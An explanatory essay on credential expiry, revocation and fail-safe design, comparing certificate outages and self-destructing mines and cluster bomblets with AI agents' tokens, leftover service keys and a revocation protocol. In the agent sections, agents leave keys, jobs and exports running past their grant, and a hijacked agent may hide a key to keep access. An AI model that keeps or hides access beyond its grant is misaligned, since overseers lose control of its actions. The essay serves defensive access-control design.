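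The attackers entered through a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix, then used unencrypted passwords they found to reach 48 more databases. The expired certificate did not let them in, but the administrator noticed them soon after inspection resumed, so a working device might have revealed them weeks earlier.

The difference between O2 and Equifax supports Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people notice a refusal much sooner than a mistaken permission. A team responded within 20 minutes when O2's software stopped serving customers, but nobody fixed Equifax's device for at least a year after it stopped inspecting traffic. If the device had blocked any traffic it could not inspect, the website would have failed and somebody would probably have replaced the certificate within a day.

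Blocking could have caused an outage each time Equifax let a certificate expire. It had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). But outages would also have forced the company to fix its renewal process long before 2017.

A single fault can also disrupt both a service and the tools that protect it. During the 2026 Microsoft outage, the company's attack-detection product, Defender XDR, had authorization errors. Its data-protection service, Purview, fell behind on alerts, and Microsoft expected to need another 24 to 48 hours to catch up, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft kämpft weiter mit den Folgen der Störung* (2026). An attacker active during those days was more likely to go unnoticed.

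### When expiring is dangerous in itself

A self-destructing mine replaces a danger that could last for decades with a brief one that is hard to avoid. On the 15-day setting, American scatterable mines can explode at any time in the last three days. If the 94 mines in a typical Gator bomb explode at an even rate, one goes off about every 46 minutes. On the four-hour setting, one goes off about every 30 seconds for 48 minutes.

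Someone who sees a mine and walks around it may avoid triggering it but can still be hurt if it explodes when its timer runs out. People nearby usually don't know when the mines landed or how long their timers were set for. If a farmer hears no explosions for a day, all the mines may be gone, or none of the timers may have run out yet.

Telling people when the mines will explode would help, but the enemy would also learn when the minefield will open. Article 6(4) of amended Protocol II requires effective advance warning of any delivery of scattered mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. It does not require warning of when the mines will self-destruct.

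In open country, self-destruction is usually better than leaving a dead mine with its charge intact. It is much worse in a village, where people may be sheltering within range of the blast and unable to leave.

The other cost falls on the army that laid the mines. Once they have destroyed themselves, the position is open unless the army lays more. Suppose defenders need a full field of 1,000 mines for ten days, and 1 percent of all the mines they lay become duds. They have to replace the field each time the old mines start to explode:

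| Setting | Longest interval between layings | Layings in ten days | Duds left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | 75 | 750 |
| 48 hours | 38 hours 24 minutes | 7 | 70 |
| 15 days | 12 days | 1 | 10 |

A short setting is safer when the army needs the mines only briefly. In a long defence, the field must be laid again each time it expires, which leaves more duds and may expose a crew to enemy fire. The attacker can also wait until bad weather or damage prevents the next laying. The 15-day setting avoids most of these problems, but its mines remain dangerous for up to five days after the defenders no longer need them. The Modular Pack Mine System allows the countdown to be restarted, which extends the field's life without adding mines.

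A software credential can also expire at a dangerous moment. Suppose an agent is moving $10,000 between two of a company's accounts, and its token lapses after the money has left one account but before it has reached the other. The agent needs a point where it can stop without leaving anything half done.

If a transfer takes at most 90 seconds and clocks may differ by a minute, the agent should start one only with at least 150 seconds left on its token. With a five-minute token, it can start transfers for the first two and a half minutes and then has to renew. If renewal fails, it stops between transfers.

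### The pressure to weaken the deadline

After an outage, the quickest way to prevent another is to set the next expiry date far in the future. This makes failures rarer but also gives people more time to forget that the certificate exists. The employee whose name was on the Senate certificate had left before it expired.

A warning before expiry is a better remedy if it leaves enough time for the repair. O2 needed almost 23 hours to find a fix and restore service, so one day's warning would barely have been enough. Thirty days would have left time to get new software from Ericsson and install it gradually. The warning should go to a team rather than one person. Sending it also requires a complete list of certificates, which neither O2 nor the Australian parliament had.

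Staggered expiry limits how much can fail at once. If an operator has four equal groups of servers whose certificates expire a week apart, a forgotten renewal disables a quarter of the servers and leaves a week to renew the next group's certificates. The remaining servers must be able to carry the load, or they will fail too.

Staggering the expiry dates doesn't help if the issuer revokes many certificates together. Harica, a certificate issuer, had to revoke all the website certificates it issued between 15 June and 15 July 2026 because they broke its own policy. *Urgent revocation of Harica SSL certificates* (2026), a notice from the German university RWTH Aachen to its website owners, dates the incident from 17 July, three days before the revocations began. Antipov (2026) reports in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* that an error in GoDaddy's documentation led to the withdrawal of 403,643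 certificates in October, and that browsers stopped trusting some government websites. A critical service therefore needs a spare certificate from a different issuer.

Outages also push organizations towards automatic renewal. After an outage disrupted its payment services, Square decided to eliminate a manual process for changing certificates. Shorter certificate lifetimes add to the pressure, since a 200-day limit makes website owners renew about twice as often. In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, an executive at the certificate issuer Sectigo predicted widespread failures around that date, when the first 200-day certificates would start to expire. Sectigo profits from selling certificates, so it has an interest in such warnings.

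Automatic renewal still depends on the issuer. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours on 8 May 2026 after finding a fault in two of its new root certificates, according to Root.cz's *Let's Encrypt pozastavil dočasně vydávání certifikátů kvůli chybě* (2026). A website that starts to renew a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life has 80 hours to spare, so the pause would not have harmed it, but a five-minute token would have lapsed during a pause of that length. As with the invoice job, automatic renewal needs a final limit, or it becomes standing access.

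Emergency access is for when normal access has failed, so it has to work without the system that failed. A reader of Born's Tech and Windows World reported that during the 2026 outage some customers could not open the Microsoft 365 admin centre, one of the places they would normally look for the problem. An emergency credential that depended on the same login service would probably have failed too.

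The danger is that an emergency credential is usually powerful and has to be available at any time, which makes it a form of standing access. A company can limit the risk in several ways:

- Two people have to release the credential together.
- Access ends after an hour, and whoever is using it cannot extend it.
- The system sends an alert at once and keeps the log where the user cannot change it.
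- Someone who did not use the access reviews it the next day and replaces the credential.

For the invoice job, a simpler override would do. The person on call could grant two extra hours once and record the reason. If staff need the override every week, the normal lifetime is too short or renewal is too unreliable, and the company should fix the underlying problem.

### Deciding what should lapse

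When renewal fails, the issuer may be down, or someone may have withdrawn the authority for a good reason. Let *S* be the harm per hour from stopping, *H* the harm per hour if the authority is in the wrong hands, and *q* the chance that it is. Letting the authority lapse is better when *qH* is greater than *S*.

If stopping costs $100 an hour and a thief could do $50,000 of damage an hour, the authority should lapse when the chance of theft is above 0.2 percent. A reduced mode that limits the damage to $500 an hour and still does all the necessary work raises that threshold to 20 percent. Reduced authority is therefore often better than either stopping or carrying on unchanged. After its outage, Square also set out to improve offline payments, which let shops keep selling while its systems are down. A limit on the size of each sale would keep the possible losses small.

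An attacker who can block renewal can make *q* much higher than it is in ordinary outages and choose when the fallback starts. The fallback must therefore never allow anything the normal mode forbids. Equifax's device broke this rule because traffic passed more freely when inspection failed than when it worked.

A workable rule is to decide for each action separately, in this order:

1. If stopping halfway is dangerous, let the action reach its next safe stopping point, and start nothing new.
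2. If the action protects people and could do little harm in the wrong hands, keep it running, raise an alarm and set a final date for the repair. If it can't run, stop whatever it was protecting, unless stopping that would be worse.
3. If a smaller version of the action would meet the urgent need at much less risk, fall back to that for a limited time.
4. Otherwise, let the authority lapse.

Suppose a hospital's agent watches the temperature of medicine refrigerators, orders supplies and updates prescriptions, and the issuer goes down:

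| Action | What happens when renewal fails |
|---|---|
| Warning staff that a refrigerator is too warm | Continues, with an alarm about the failed renewal |
| Ordering supplies | Continues for one day, for listed medicines only and up to a fixed sum |
| Changing a prescription | Finishes any change already in progress, then stops, and staff make changes themselves |

The hospital can do this only if each action has its own credential. With one credential for everything, it would have to choose between losing the temperature warnings and leaving prescriptions open to anyone who stole it.

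Protecting somebody is not enough to exempt a function from expiry. A minefield protects the army that laid it, but it can kill anyone who walks into it, so it fails the test in step 2. It should expire on schedule, and if the position still needs defending, a commander should have to decide to lay the mines again.

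## Permissions and work that outlast the deadline

An army still has to clear a minefield after the mines expire, and a company may have similar work to do after an agent's token expires. Expiry doesn't stop a session the agent opened earlier, a job it scheduled or a key it created, unless the services running them check the agent's authority again. Zhou and Zhang count this among the basic difficulties of controlling agents' access. For example, a delayed operation can run after its approval has ended, and a second agent can keep working after the first has changed its plan.

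### What a 15-minute token leaves behind

Suppose a user asks an agent for her company's sales figures and gives it a token that lasts from 09:00 to 09:15. The agent does four things with it:

- **Minute 2:** it opens a session with the sales database.
- **Minute 10:** it schedules a job to update the figures at 2 a.m. every night.
- **Minute 10:** it creates a service key, a credential for a program rather than a person, so that the job can log in. The key has no expiry date.
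- **Minute 14:** it requests an export of the full sales history, which the storage service accepts and puts in a queue.

Every service enforces the token's deadline exactly, and nobody intervenes afterwards.

| | Minute 16 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Refused | Refused |
| Database session | Open | Open, unless the connection has dropped or the database limits sessions |
| Nightly job | Waiting for its first run | Has run 30 times |
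| Service key | Works | Works |
| Export | Waiting in the queue | Finished, and the copy still exists |

The session survives because many services check a credential only at login. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a database token that also lasts 15 minutes, and its expiry doesn't affect a session that is already open. Some products can disconnect users when their credentials expire. Teleport, an access-control product, has a setting that does this for certificates, documented in *auth preference*, but an administrator can turn it off.

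The service key is the most dangerous item because it works for anyone who copies it. By day 30 it has lasted nearly 2,880 times as long as the token. The token's 15-minute limit gives little protection, because anyone who steals the token can create a new key with a single request. Anyone choosing a lifetime should treat a token that can create keys as lasting as long as the longest-lived key it can create. Most agents should not have permission to create keys.

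The nightly job may be what the user wanted, or she may have needed the figures for only one meeting. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes outdated or excessive as work goes on. Token expiry solves only part of this problem, because a task can finish long before its token expires. They also suggest tracking the task's lifetime and how many times the agent has acted, since a call that is valid as the first step may not be valid as the fiftieth. The user could limit the nightly job to 30 runs, for example. Asking her to approve every run would be worse, because people who get too many requests tend to grant broad permission to stop them.

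### Inherited expiry

A rule that a derived permission must expire no later than its parent would have stopped the service key from outlasting the deadline. If the agent asks at 09:10 for a key that lasts until 17:00, the issuer sets the key to expire at 09:15. Kerberos applied this rule to its service tickets in 1988.

The rule would also make the nightly job fail on its first run, which is the right result if the user wanted the figures only once. If she wants them every night, she should approve the job separately, perhaps for 30 days, and the key should inherit its deadline from that approval instead of from the 15-minute token.

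An issuer can enforce the rule by writing the earlier expiry date into the new credential or by recording which credential each new one came from. HashiCorp's *Tokens* describes the second method in Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues credentials. When a token expires or someone revokes it, Vault also revokes every token created from it, along with any temporary credentials that Vault issued to those tokens. Otherwise a user could escape revocation by creating an endless chain of new tokens.

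Vault also gives the creator of a token a reference to it, called an accessor. A scheduler can store the accessor with the job's number and use it to revoke the job's token as soon as the job finishes. The accessor can look up, renew or revoke the token but can't be used in its place, so the scheduler never has to keep the token itself.

As an exception, Vault lets a user with enough privileges create an orphan token, which has no parent and so survives when its creator's token ends. An administrator can also revoke a parent token and turn its immediate children into orphans. Orphans are useful for a service that has to outlast the person who set it up, but each one needs its own deadline. Vault's tree also covers only what Vault issued, so if the agent creates a key directly at a cloud provider, Vault has no record of it and can't revoke it.

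### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Macaroons enforce inherited expiry without a record of which token came from which or a call to the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes them as tokens that carry a list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat before passing the token on, but the recipient can't remove it.

The method relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Suppose a storage service gives the agent a macaroon that expires at 09:15, and the agent wants a helper to have access only until 09:05:

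1. The service computes a code, *s*₀, from a random identifier and a secret key *K* that only the service knows.
2. It uses *s*₀ as the key to compute a second code, *s*₁, from the caveat "no later than 09:15." It gives the agent the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁.
3. The agent uses *s*₁ as the key to compute *s*₂ from "no later than 09:05." It gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁.
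4. When the helper makes a request, the service starts from *K*, recomputes all three codes and compares the last one with *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

In symbols:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "no later than 09:15")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "no later than 09:05")

To remove the 09:05 limit, the helper would need *s*₁, which it never received. It can add "no later than 17:00," but every caveat has to hold, so the earliest deadline in the list always applies.

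Caveats can restrict more than time. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a web forum holds a macaroon that covers 401 blocks of stored data and is valid until 8 May 2013. The forum derives a macaroon for a user that covers a single block, works only from one network address and expires on 1 May. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The nightly job's macaroon could require new proof each night that the user's approval still stands, so the user could revoke access before the macaroon expired.

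The main drawback of macaroons is that only the service with the secret key can verify them, whereas anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a signed JWT. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over some older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Researchers have since applied macaroons to agents. Zhou and Zhang, for example, describe CAPMAS, a system that uses them to limit what each agent can pass on. They add that choosing the initial scope may still depend on a language model, so a macaroon can reliably preserve a limit that was wrong from the start.

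### Where services break the rule

A macaroon's restrictions carry over only to macaroons derived from it. If a service lets the holder of a five-minute macaroon create an ordinary key with no expiry date, the key will still work after the macaroon expires. To prevent this, the service has to apply the macaroon's deadline to the key, or the issuer has to add a caveat that forbids creating keys.

OAuth leaves a similar gap when one service calls another. In the calendar example, the server needs a separate token to call a second service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to get one. The server sends the issuer the token it received, and the issuer returns a new one for the second service.

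The standard does not require the new token to expire with the old one. According to Jones and colleagues, the exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the two, although the first deadline may influence the second. Whether revoking the first token also ends the second depends on the product. The issuer can include a refresh token if the server needs access after the original credential has stopped working, for instance when the user is away. Jones and colleagues expect refresh tokens to be unusual when one temporary credential replaces another, and the new token in their example lasts one minute. But an issuer could follow the standard and still exchange a 15-minute token for months of access.

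A buyer can test for this by exchanging a token that has two minutes left, then checking when the new token expires and whether a refresh token came with it.

### Late writes and fencing numbers

An operation can also start before the deadline and take effect after it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that ties each temporary permission to one phase of a task. When the phase closes, the monitor removes the permission from the agent's list of available actions and rejects any attempt to reuse it. The agent can't reopen the permission through anything it writes; that takes a trusted event, such as a new phase or a person's approval. But a call the monitor allowed just before the phase closed may still be on its way, so it needs another check where it takes effect.

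Kleppmann (2016) explains the problem for leases like those of Gray and Cheriton. Suppose the nightly job takes a one-minute lease on the sales file, and its machine freezes for two minutes. The lease expires and a replacement job takes a new one. When the first machine recovers, its program resumes where it stopped and overwrites the replacement's work.

Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. A network delay can cause the same error even if the program never freezes. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which data took about 90 seconds to arrive. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

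His remedy is a fencing number. The lease service numbers its leases in increasing order, and each write carries the number of its lease. If the first job has lease 33 and its replacement has lease 34, the storage service records 34 when the replacement writes, then rejects the first job's late write. This method doesn't need an accurate clock, but the storage service has to check the number on every write.

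Fencing numbers enforce the order of writes but not the deadline. If the replacement has taken lease 34 but not yet written anything, the storage service will still accept writes from the expired job with lease 33. An expired job can also still write if there is no replacement. To make the end of lease 33 final, someone has to set the storage service directly to refuse every number below 34.

Fencing isn't always worth the extra work. Kleppmann distinguishes leases that prevent corrupted data from those that only save duplicate effort. If two copies of the nightly job would only send the user the same report twice, she doesn't need fencing.

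### Proving that a grant can do nothing more

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) extends this kind of fence to everything descended from one grant. It starts with a shutdown that appears complete. The controller has received confirmation that the task is cancelled, revoked the first token and detected that the agent's process has exited. But a remote worker can still complete a reservation the agent made earlier, using a message that a queue has already accepted.

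Zhu and Wang therefore follow the whole "consequence graph," which links the original grant to everything that can still act because of it. This includes tokens, scheduled jobs, queued messages, other agents, reservations and operations that a service has prepared but not completed. Some of these may also serve other users, so deleting a shared worker when one user's grant ends could interrupt another user's work. The worker can continue if the other user's grant is enough by itself and the system formally moves the remaining work to that grant. If the work needs both grants, it has to stop.

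The aim is a state they call quiescence. A grant is quiescent when no covered service can accept another protected operation under it, and when the system has accounted for every relevant operation accepted earlier. The agent may still be running under another grant, and nothing it has already done is reversed. The protocol works as follows:

1. The issuer retires the current version of the grant, so nobody can create new permissions from it.
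2. The system identifies everything that depends on the retired version.
3. Each service that can carry out a protected operation installs a fence. From then on, it refuses operations that rely on the retired version.
4. Each service reports what has closed, what it accepted before the fence, what has moved to another grant and what it cannot determine.
5. The system matches every message sent between services with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry.

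A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete. "Not-Quiescent" means there is evidence that something is still live. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns this verdict into success, so a system can't report that it found nothing just because it stopped looking after an hour.

The evidence has to come from the place where an operation could still take effect. For the sales example, the protocol would require roughly this:

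| Item | Proof that it is closed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Service key | The issuer has withdrawn it, every service has had time to learn of this, and any keys created with it are also closed | Revoking the agent's original token |
| Nightly job | The scheduler and database refuse work under the old grant, and every run already started is accounted for | The agent's process has ended |
| Queued export | A receipt shows that it finished or can no longer happen | The storage service has acknowledged a request to cancel |
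| Message between two services | A receipt matches its unique number | Both services report empty queues |

The last row matters because one service may check its outgoing queue just before sending a message, while the other checks its incoming queue just before receiving it. Both reports are accurate even though the message is still in transit.

Expiry counts as proof only if the clock is trustworthy, the largest clock error and delay are known, and the evidence covers anything the credential created. The expired 15-minute token would therefore prove very little about the sales example.

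### How Zhu and Wang tested it

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 test cases on it. The most useful ones compare different ways of stopping work that an agent has already scheduled. In each, a worker acknowledged a request to cancel and then attempted the operation anyway:

| Measures taken | Cases | Result of the late operation |
|---|---|---|
| Request to cancel | 2 | Accepted in both |
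| Request to cancel, and the issuer retires the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| The same, plus a fence at the service | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process still holding old data | 1 | Refused |

The fence caused the difference, since the work was scheduled at the same point in the first three rows. Retiring the grant stopped new permissions but not the operation already under way.

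The other ten cases tested the records and verdicts. Two with missing evidence ended as Indeterminate, and two with work still open or a message in transit ended as Not-Quiescent. All 17 cases gave the results Zhu and Wang had specified. A checker they wrote separately gave the same results for all 17 and rejected 44 records they had falsified. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints in those records, so the checker had to detect that the events themselves made no sense.

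These results show that the software follows its design, but not that the design would work across real companies' systems. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, no outside service took part, and the protected operations were harmless records on a local system. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the protocol never wrongly declares a grant quiescent, but the proofs assume that the inventory of services is complete and that every protected operation passes through a fence.

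Those assumptions are demanding. A service that has no fence, no reliable status check and no trustworthy expiry stays Indeterminate, possibly forever. The Azure storage links described earlier would be a hard case, because Azure kept no record of them. A permanent network failure can also prevent a verdict of Quiescent, and a compromised service could supply false evidence. Most companies today can realistically use the work as a list of questions for their suppliers, starting with whether each service can refuse all work descended from a named grant.

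### A minefield record for software

A mine with a flat battery still has to be found and cleared, and the clearance team needs the records that Article 9 of amended Protocol II requires. Article 3(6) forbids mines whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine itself has stopped working. An expired token that leaves a working key behind is similar, because one dangerous function outlasts the rest.

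A company can keep a similar record of everything its agents leave behind:

| Minefield record | Software record | Entry for the service key |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated area | The service and account | Sales database, reporting account |
| Number and type of mines | Each key, session, job, queued operation or other agent | One service key, able to read sales data |
| Date and time of laying | Time of creation, and the grant and person behind it | Minute 10, under the user's 15-minute grant |
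| Self-destruction period | Expiry time, or a note that there is none | None |

The software record also needs some details that a minefield record does not:

- **What it can create.** A mine can't lay more mines, but a key may be able to create more keys.
- **What depends on it.** Another team may have started using the key for its own reports.
- **Who can stop it and how.** The record should name a team, because an individual may leave.
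- **Proof that it has ended.** This could be a refused login or a receipt for a finished export, with the date of the check.

The services that create these items should write the record at the moment of creation, because a hijacked agent could leave out a key in order to keep it. A company that tries to list its agents' keys only after a theft is in much the same position as the Gulf War units that met unrecorded Gator minefields.

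The record needs protection too. Vault's list of accessors helps an administrator find and revoke active tokens, but HashiCorp warns that someone with permission to use the list could revoke every token and shut down everything that relies on them. Fewer people should therefore be able to revoke tokens than to read the record.

In the sales example, a weekly search of the record for items that have no expiry date or whose grant has ended would find the service key within seven days. The team would first check whether anything else depends on the key and give any such work its own credential. It would then revoke the key, delete the nightly job, close the database session and confirm that a login with the old key fails. The team would still have to decide what to do with the exported sales history, because ending access does not delete data that has already been copied.

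## Testing a claim that expiry is reliable

A weekly search can find a key that has outlasted its grant, but anyone choosing a mine or a token service needs to know in advance how often expiry will fail. Makers usually cite a test result, but the failure rate in use can be much higher. In tests of the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, between 1 and 2.3 percent failed to explode. About 10 percent of those Israel fired in southern Lebanon in 2006 failed.

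An artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets and scatters them over the target. Each should explode on landing. If it doesn't, a fuse that starts burning in flight and lasts 15 seconds should set it off, usually five to seven seconds after it lands. This is expiry with a very short deadline. Many governments regarded the M85 as the best munition of its kind.

### What the researchers counted in Lebanon

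*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the test results with findings on the ground. King is a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, and Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute. Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and opposes cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading negotiations for a ban. These interests are a reason to look closely at the counts.

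One of the team's sites, CBU 805, surrounds a house near the village of Aytarun, among olive trees and cactus. The team found three of the tail units that this type of shell sheds as it opens, so three shells had opened there, each releasing 49 bomblets, for a total of 147. The team excluded a fourth shell, which was buried 1.5 metres deep and had not opened. They found six duds, and the Lebanese army had already removed 11 more from positions that the team had inspected, so 17 of the 147 bomblets, or 11.6 percent, were duds. One of the duds may have come from the fourth shell, and without it the rate is 10.9 percent.

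The researchers could calculate a rate at two other sites:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.7% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.6% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| All three | At most 8 | 392 | 42 | At least 10.7% |

King and colleagues give the first two rates as 9.6 and 11.5 percent. If bomblets fail independently, the count at CBU 805 fits a true rate of about 7 to 18 percent. It doesn't fit 1 percent, which would have left one or two duds.

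The researchers acknowledge a bias in their sample. They learned of sites from reports of unexploded bomblets, so a shell that left no duds could not appear in the study. At a 1 percent failure rate, about 61 percent of shells would leave none. The average failure rate for all M85s in Lebanon may therefore be lower than 10 percent. Another clearance group estimated 1.5 to 3 percent at one site after a brief visit, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

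But selection can't explain the duds if the 1 percent claim is true. At that rate, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as one did at CBU 601 Alpha. The UN-backed clearance centre in Lebanon put the number of bomblets of all types at around four million, enough to fill about 82,000 such shells, and M85s were a small part of that total.

The researchers also excluded 43 duds at CBU 601 Alpha that came from three shells that had opened too low or not at all. This is reasonable for judging the bomblet, but a farmer has to deal with those duds too. When they are included, the site's failure rate is 25 percent.

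### What governments answered

When the study came out in December 2007, several governments with M85s had already taken a position on the tests. In April 2003, the British armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, told Parliament that the army's extended-range bomblet shell, apparently the one that carried the M85, had a "proven maximum" failure rate of 2 percent (Hansard, 2003). The defence ministry later said that commanders in Iraq that year had assumed a rate of 0.74 percent, based on British acceptance tests. After 2.3 percent of British M85s failed in tests on a Norwegian range in 2005, the ministry combined the two results and reported 1.9 percent.

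None of these figures came from a battlefield. A 0.74 percent failure rate would have left about 760 duds among the 102,802 M85s that British forces fired in Iraq. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four duds per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total. His memory is weak evidence for a precise rate, but the ministry had little evidence to counter it. Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011) records that Ingram told Parliament in July 2003 that his ministry had not reviewed the civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions after the wars in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan.

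Norway was more open with its results and changed its policy because of them. In 2004 it announced a 1 percent limit on the failure rate in any climate and on any terrain. When tests of its own M85s then gave 2.04 percent, the defence minister ordered a larger trial, which gave 1.11 percent. The government extended its moratorium on using M85s. Switzerland said that it had modified its version, but King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure.

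Britain proposed that the new treaty ban only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism. The negotiators did not accept this exemption, and the 2008 Convention requires much more than a self-destruct device. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) reports that France withdrew its self-destructing bomblet in connection with signing the Convention.

Lithuania revived the argument when it left the Convention in March 2025, claiming in its notice of withdrawal that newer munitions with self-destruct features had reduced the risk to civilians. Østern replied in *M85 study revisited* (2025) that no such improved munitions exist. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied the unchanged text of the original study, rejected any claim that a submunition can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat. Neither document offers new field counts, so they don't prove that every newer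 design performs as badly. But the passage Østern quotes from Lithuania's notice gives no failure rate, and a government that wants to rely on the device should have to supply one.

### Why the tests said little about the backup

In the 2006 trial, Norwegian gunners fired 9,408 M85s at a flat field of hard gravel. Sensors recorded the time and place of each explosion, so the testers could tell which mechanism had caused it:

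| Outcome | Bomblets |
|---|---|
| Exploded without needing the self-destruct device | 9,278 |
| Exploded because of the self-destruct device | 26 |
| Dud that had armed, so both mechanisms failed | 9 |
| Dud that had not fully armed | 95 |

On hard ground the impact fuze nearly always worked, so the self-destruct device was needed only 35 times. It failed in nine of those cases, or 26 percent. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about one in eight to more than two in five. Without the device, the trial would have left 130 duds instead of 104, raising the overall failure rate from 1.11 percent to 1.38 percent, so the low overall rate was almost entirely due to the impact fuze.

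These figures are easy to mix up. Human Rights Watch (2025) told a treaty meeting that about 10 percent of submunitions failed to explode on impact and that 25 percent of the self-destructing ones did not work as intended. In the original study, the 10 percent is the share in Lebanon that remained as duds after both mechanisms should have detonated them, and the 25 percent comes from those 35 bomblets on the Norwegian range.

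Soft ground and plants can cushion a bomblet's landing, so the impact fuze fails more often and more bomblets depend on the backup. In 1999, Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range, found no bomblets caught in them, and concluded that vegetation made no difference, but olive trees in Lebanon caught many. The testers also avoided bad weather, suspending the 2006 trial for a day because wind noise interfered with their microphones.

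It is less clear how difficult the conditions in Lebanon were. King and colleagues considered them favourable, with mostly hard, lightly vegetated ground and gun crews under little pressure. But *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), published by the Geneva demining centre GICHD, cites the former head of the UN clearance effort as saying that many target areas were thick with bushes, citrus trees and banana plants. He was describing all the cluster munitions used there, while the three M85 sites with a calculated failure rate had mostly stony or hard soil. If King and colleagues are right, an army should expect a failure rate above 10 percent on soft ground. If the M85s mostly fell in thick vegetation, the rate might be lower in open country.

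The firing charge also mattered. The M85's failure rate in Norway was 0.92 percent with the weaker charge and 1.47 percent with the stronger one. The published average of 1.11 percent doesn't show this difference. Israel has guns that can fire a stronger charge than either. Someone who always fires at long range needs the failure rate for the strong charge and can't get it from a test of the weak one.

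### Faults that disable the backup too

The M85's impact fuze and self-destruct device share a detonator, and both depend on the bomblet arming itself in flight. Østern counts at least 20 things that can go wrong before either device can work. If the arming sequence stops halfway, the self-destruct device fails along with the fuze, which is a common-cause failure.

Let *c* be the chance of a shared fault, *f* the chance that the fuze fails when there is no shared fault, and *s* the chance that the backup then fails as well. A dud results either from the shared fault or, without one, from both mechanisms failing:

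*P*(dud) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*fs*

Suppose that the shared fault occurs in 2 percent of bomblets and that the fuze fails in 10 percent of the rest. A manufacturer who ignores the shared fault would predict the figures in the middle column:

| Backup failure rate, *s* | Prediction without shared faults, *fs* | Actual dud rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 3.96% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.98% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.10% |
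| 0% | 0% | 2% |

Even a perfect backup leaves 2 percent, so *c* sets a minimum. Getting below it requires removing the shared fault or adding a backup that doesn't depend on the same parts.

In the Norwegian trial, *c* was about 1.01 percent (the 95 unarmed duds), *f* was 0.38 percent and *s* was 26 percent. The formula then gives the observed 1.11 percent. A perfect self-destruct device would have lowered this only to 1.01 percent. The true value of *c* may be slightly higher, because a faulty shared detonator could also have caused some of the nine armed duds.

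In Lebanon, about half of the duds from normally opened shells had fully armed. The dud rate was about 10 percent, so roughly 5 percent of bomblets failed to arm, and in another 5 percent both mechanisms failed after arming. The shared arming fault was about five times as common as on the range, and the double failure about fifty times as common. If the backup still failed a quarter of the time, the impact fuze must have failed in about one landing in five, compared with one in 270 on gravel. Removing only the arming faults would have halved the number of duds but still left far more than expected from the tests.

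The formula also applies to the treaty limit of one live mine in 1,000 after 120 days. If a fault in one mine out of 500 stops the timer and keeps the mine live past its battery life, the design exceeds the limit however well the two mechanisms perform in the other 499. A tester can measure *s* by disabling the main mechanism and seeing whether the backup works. The tester has to find *c* by putting complete munitions through storage, launch and landing, then examining the duds.

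### What a clean test proves

Suppose a device fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials support a failure rate below about 3 percent. To support one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials, and more if there are failures. King and colleagues give exact numbers, including these:

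| Failures observed | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

They suggest that a tester who sees a failure can continue to the larger number of trials. This makes the test somewhat easier to pass than it appears, because the tester gets several chances to stop when the results are favorable. Fixing the number of trials in advance is safer.

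The Pentagon's nearly 67,000 range tests of self-destructing mines left no live mines. This supports a failure rate below about 0.0045 percent, lower than the 0.01 percent the Pentagon claimed, but only for mines in the same condition as those tested and laid the same way. GAO's disputed count from Kuwait suggested a rate at least 100 times as high as the Pentagon's claim.

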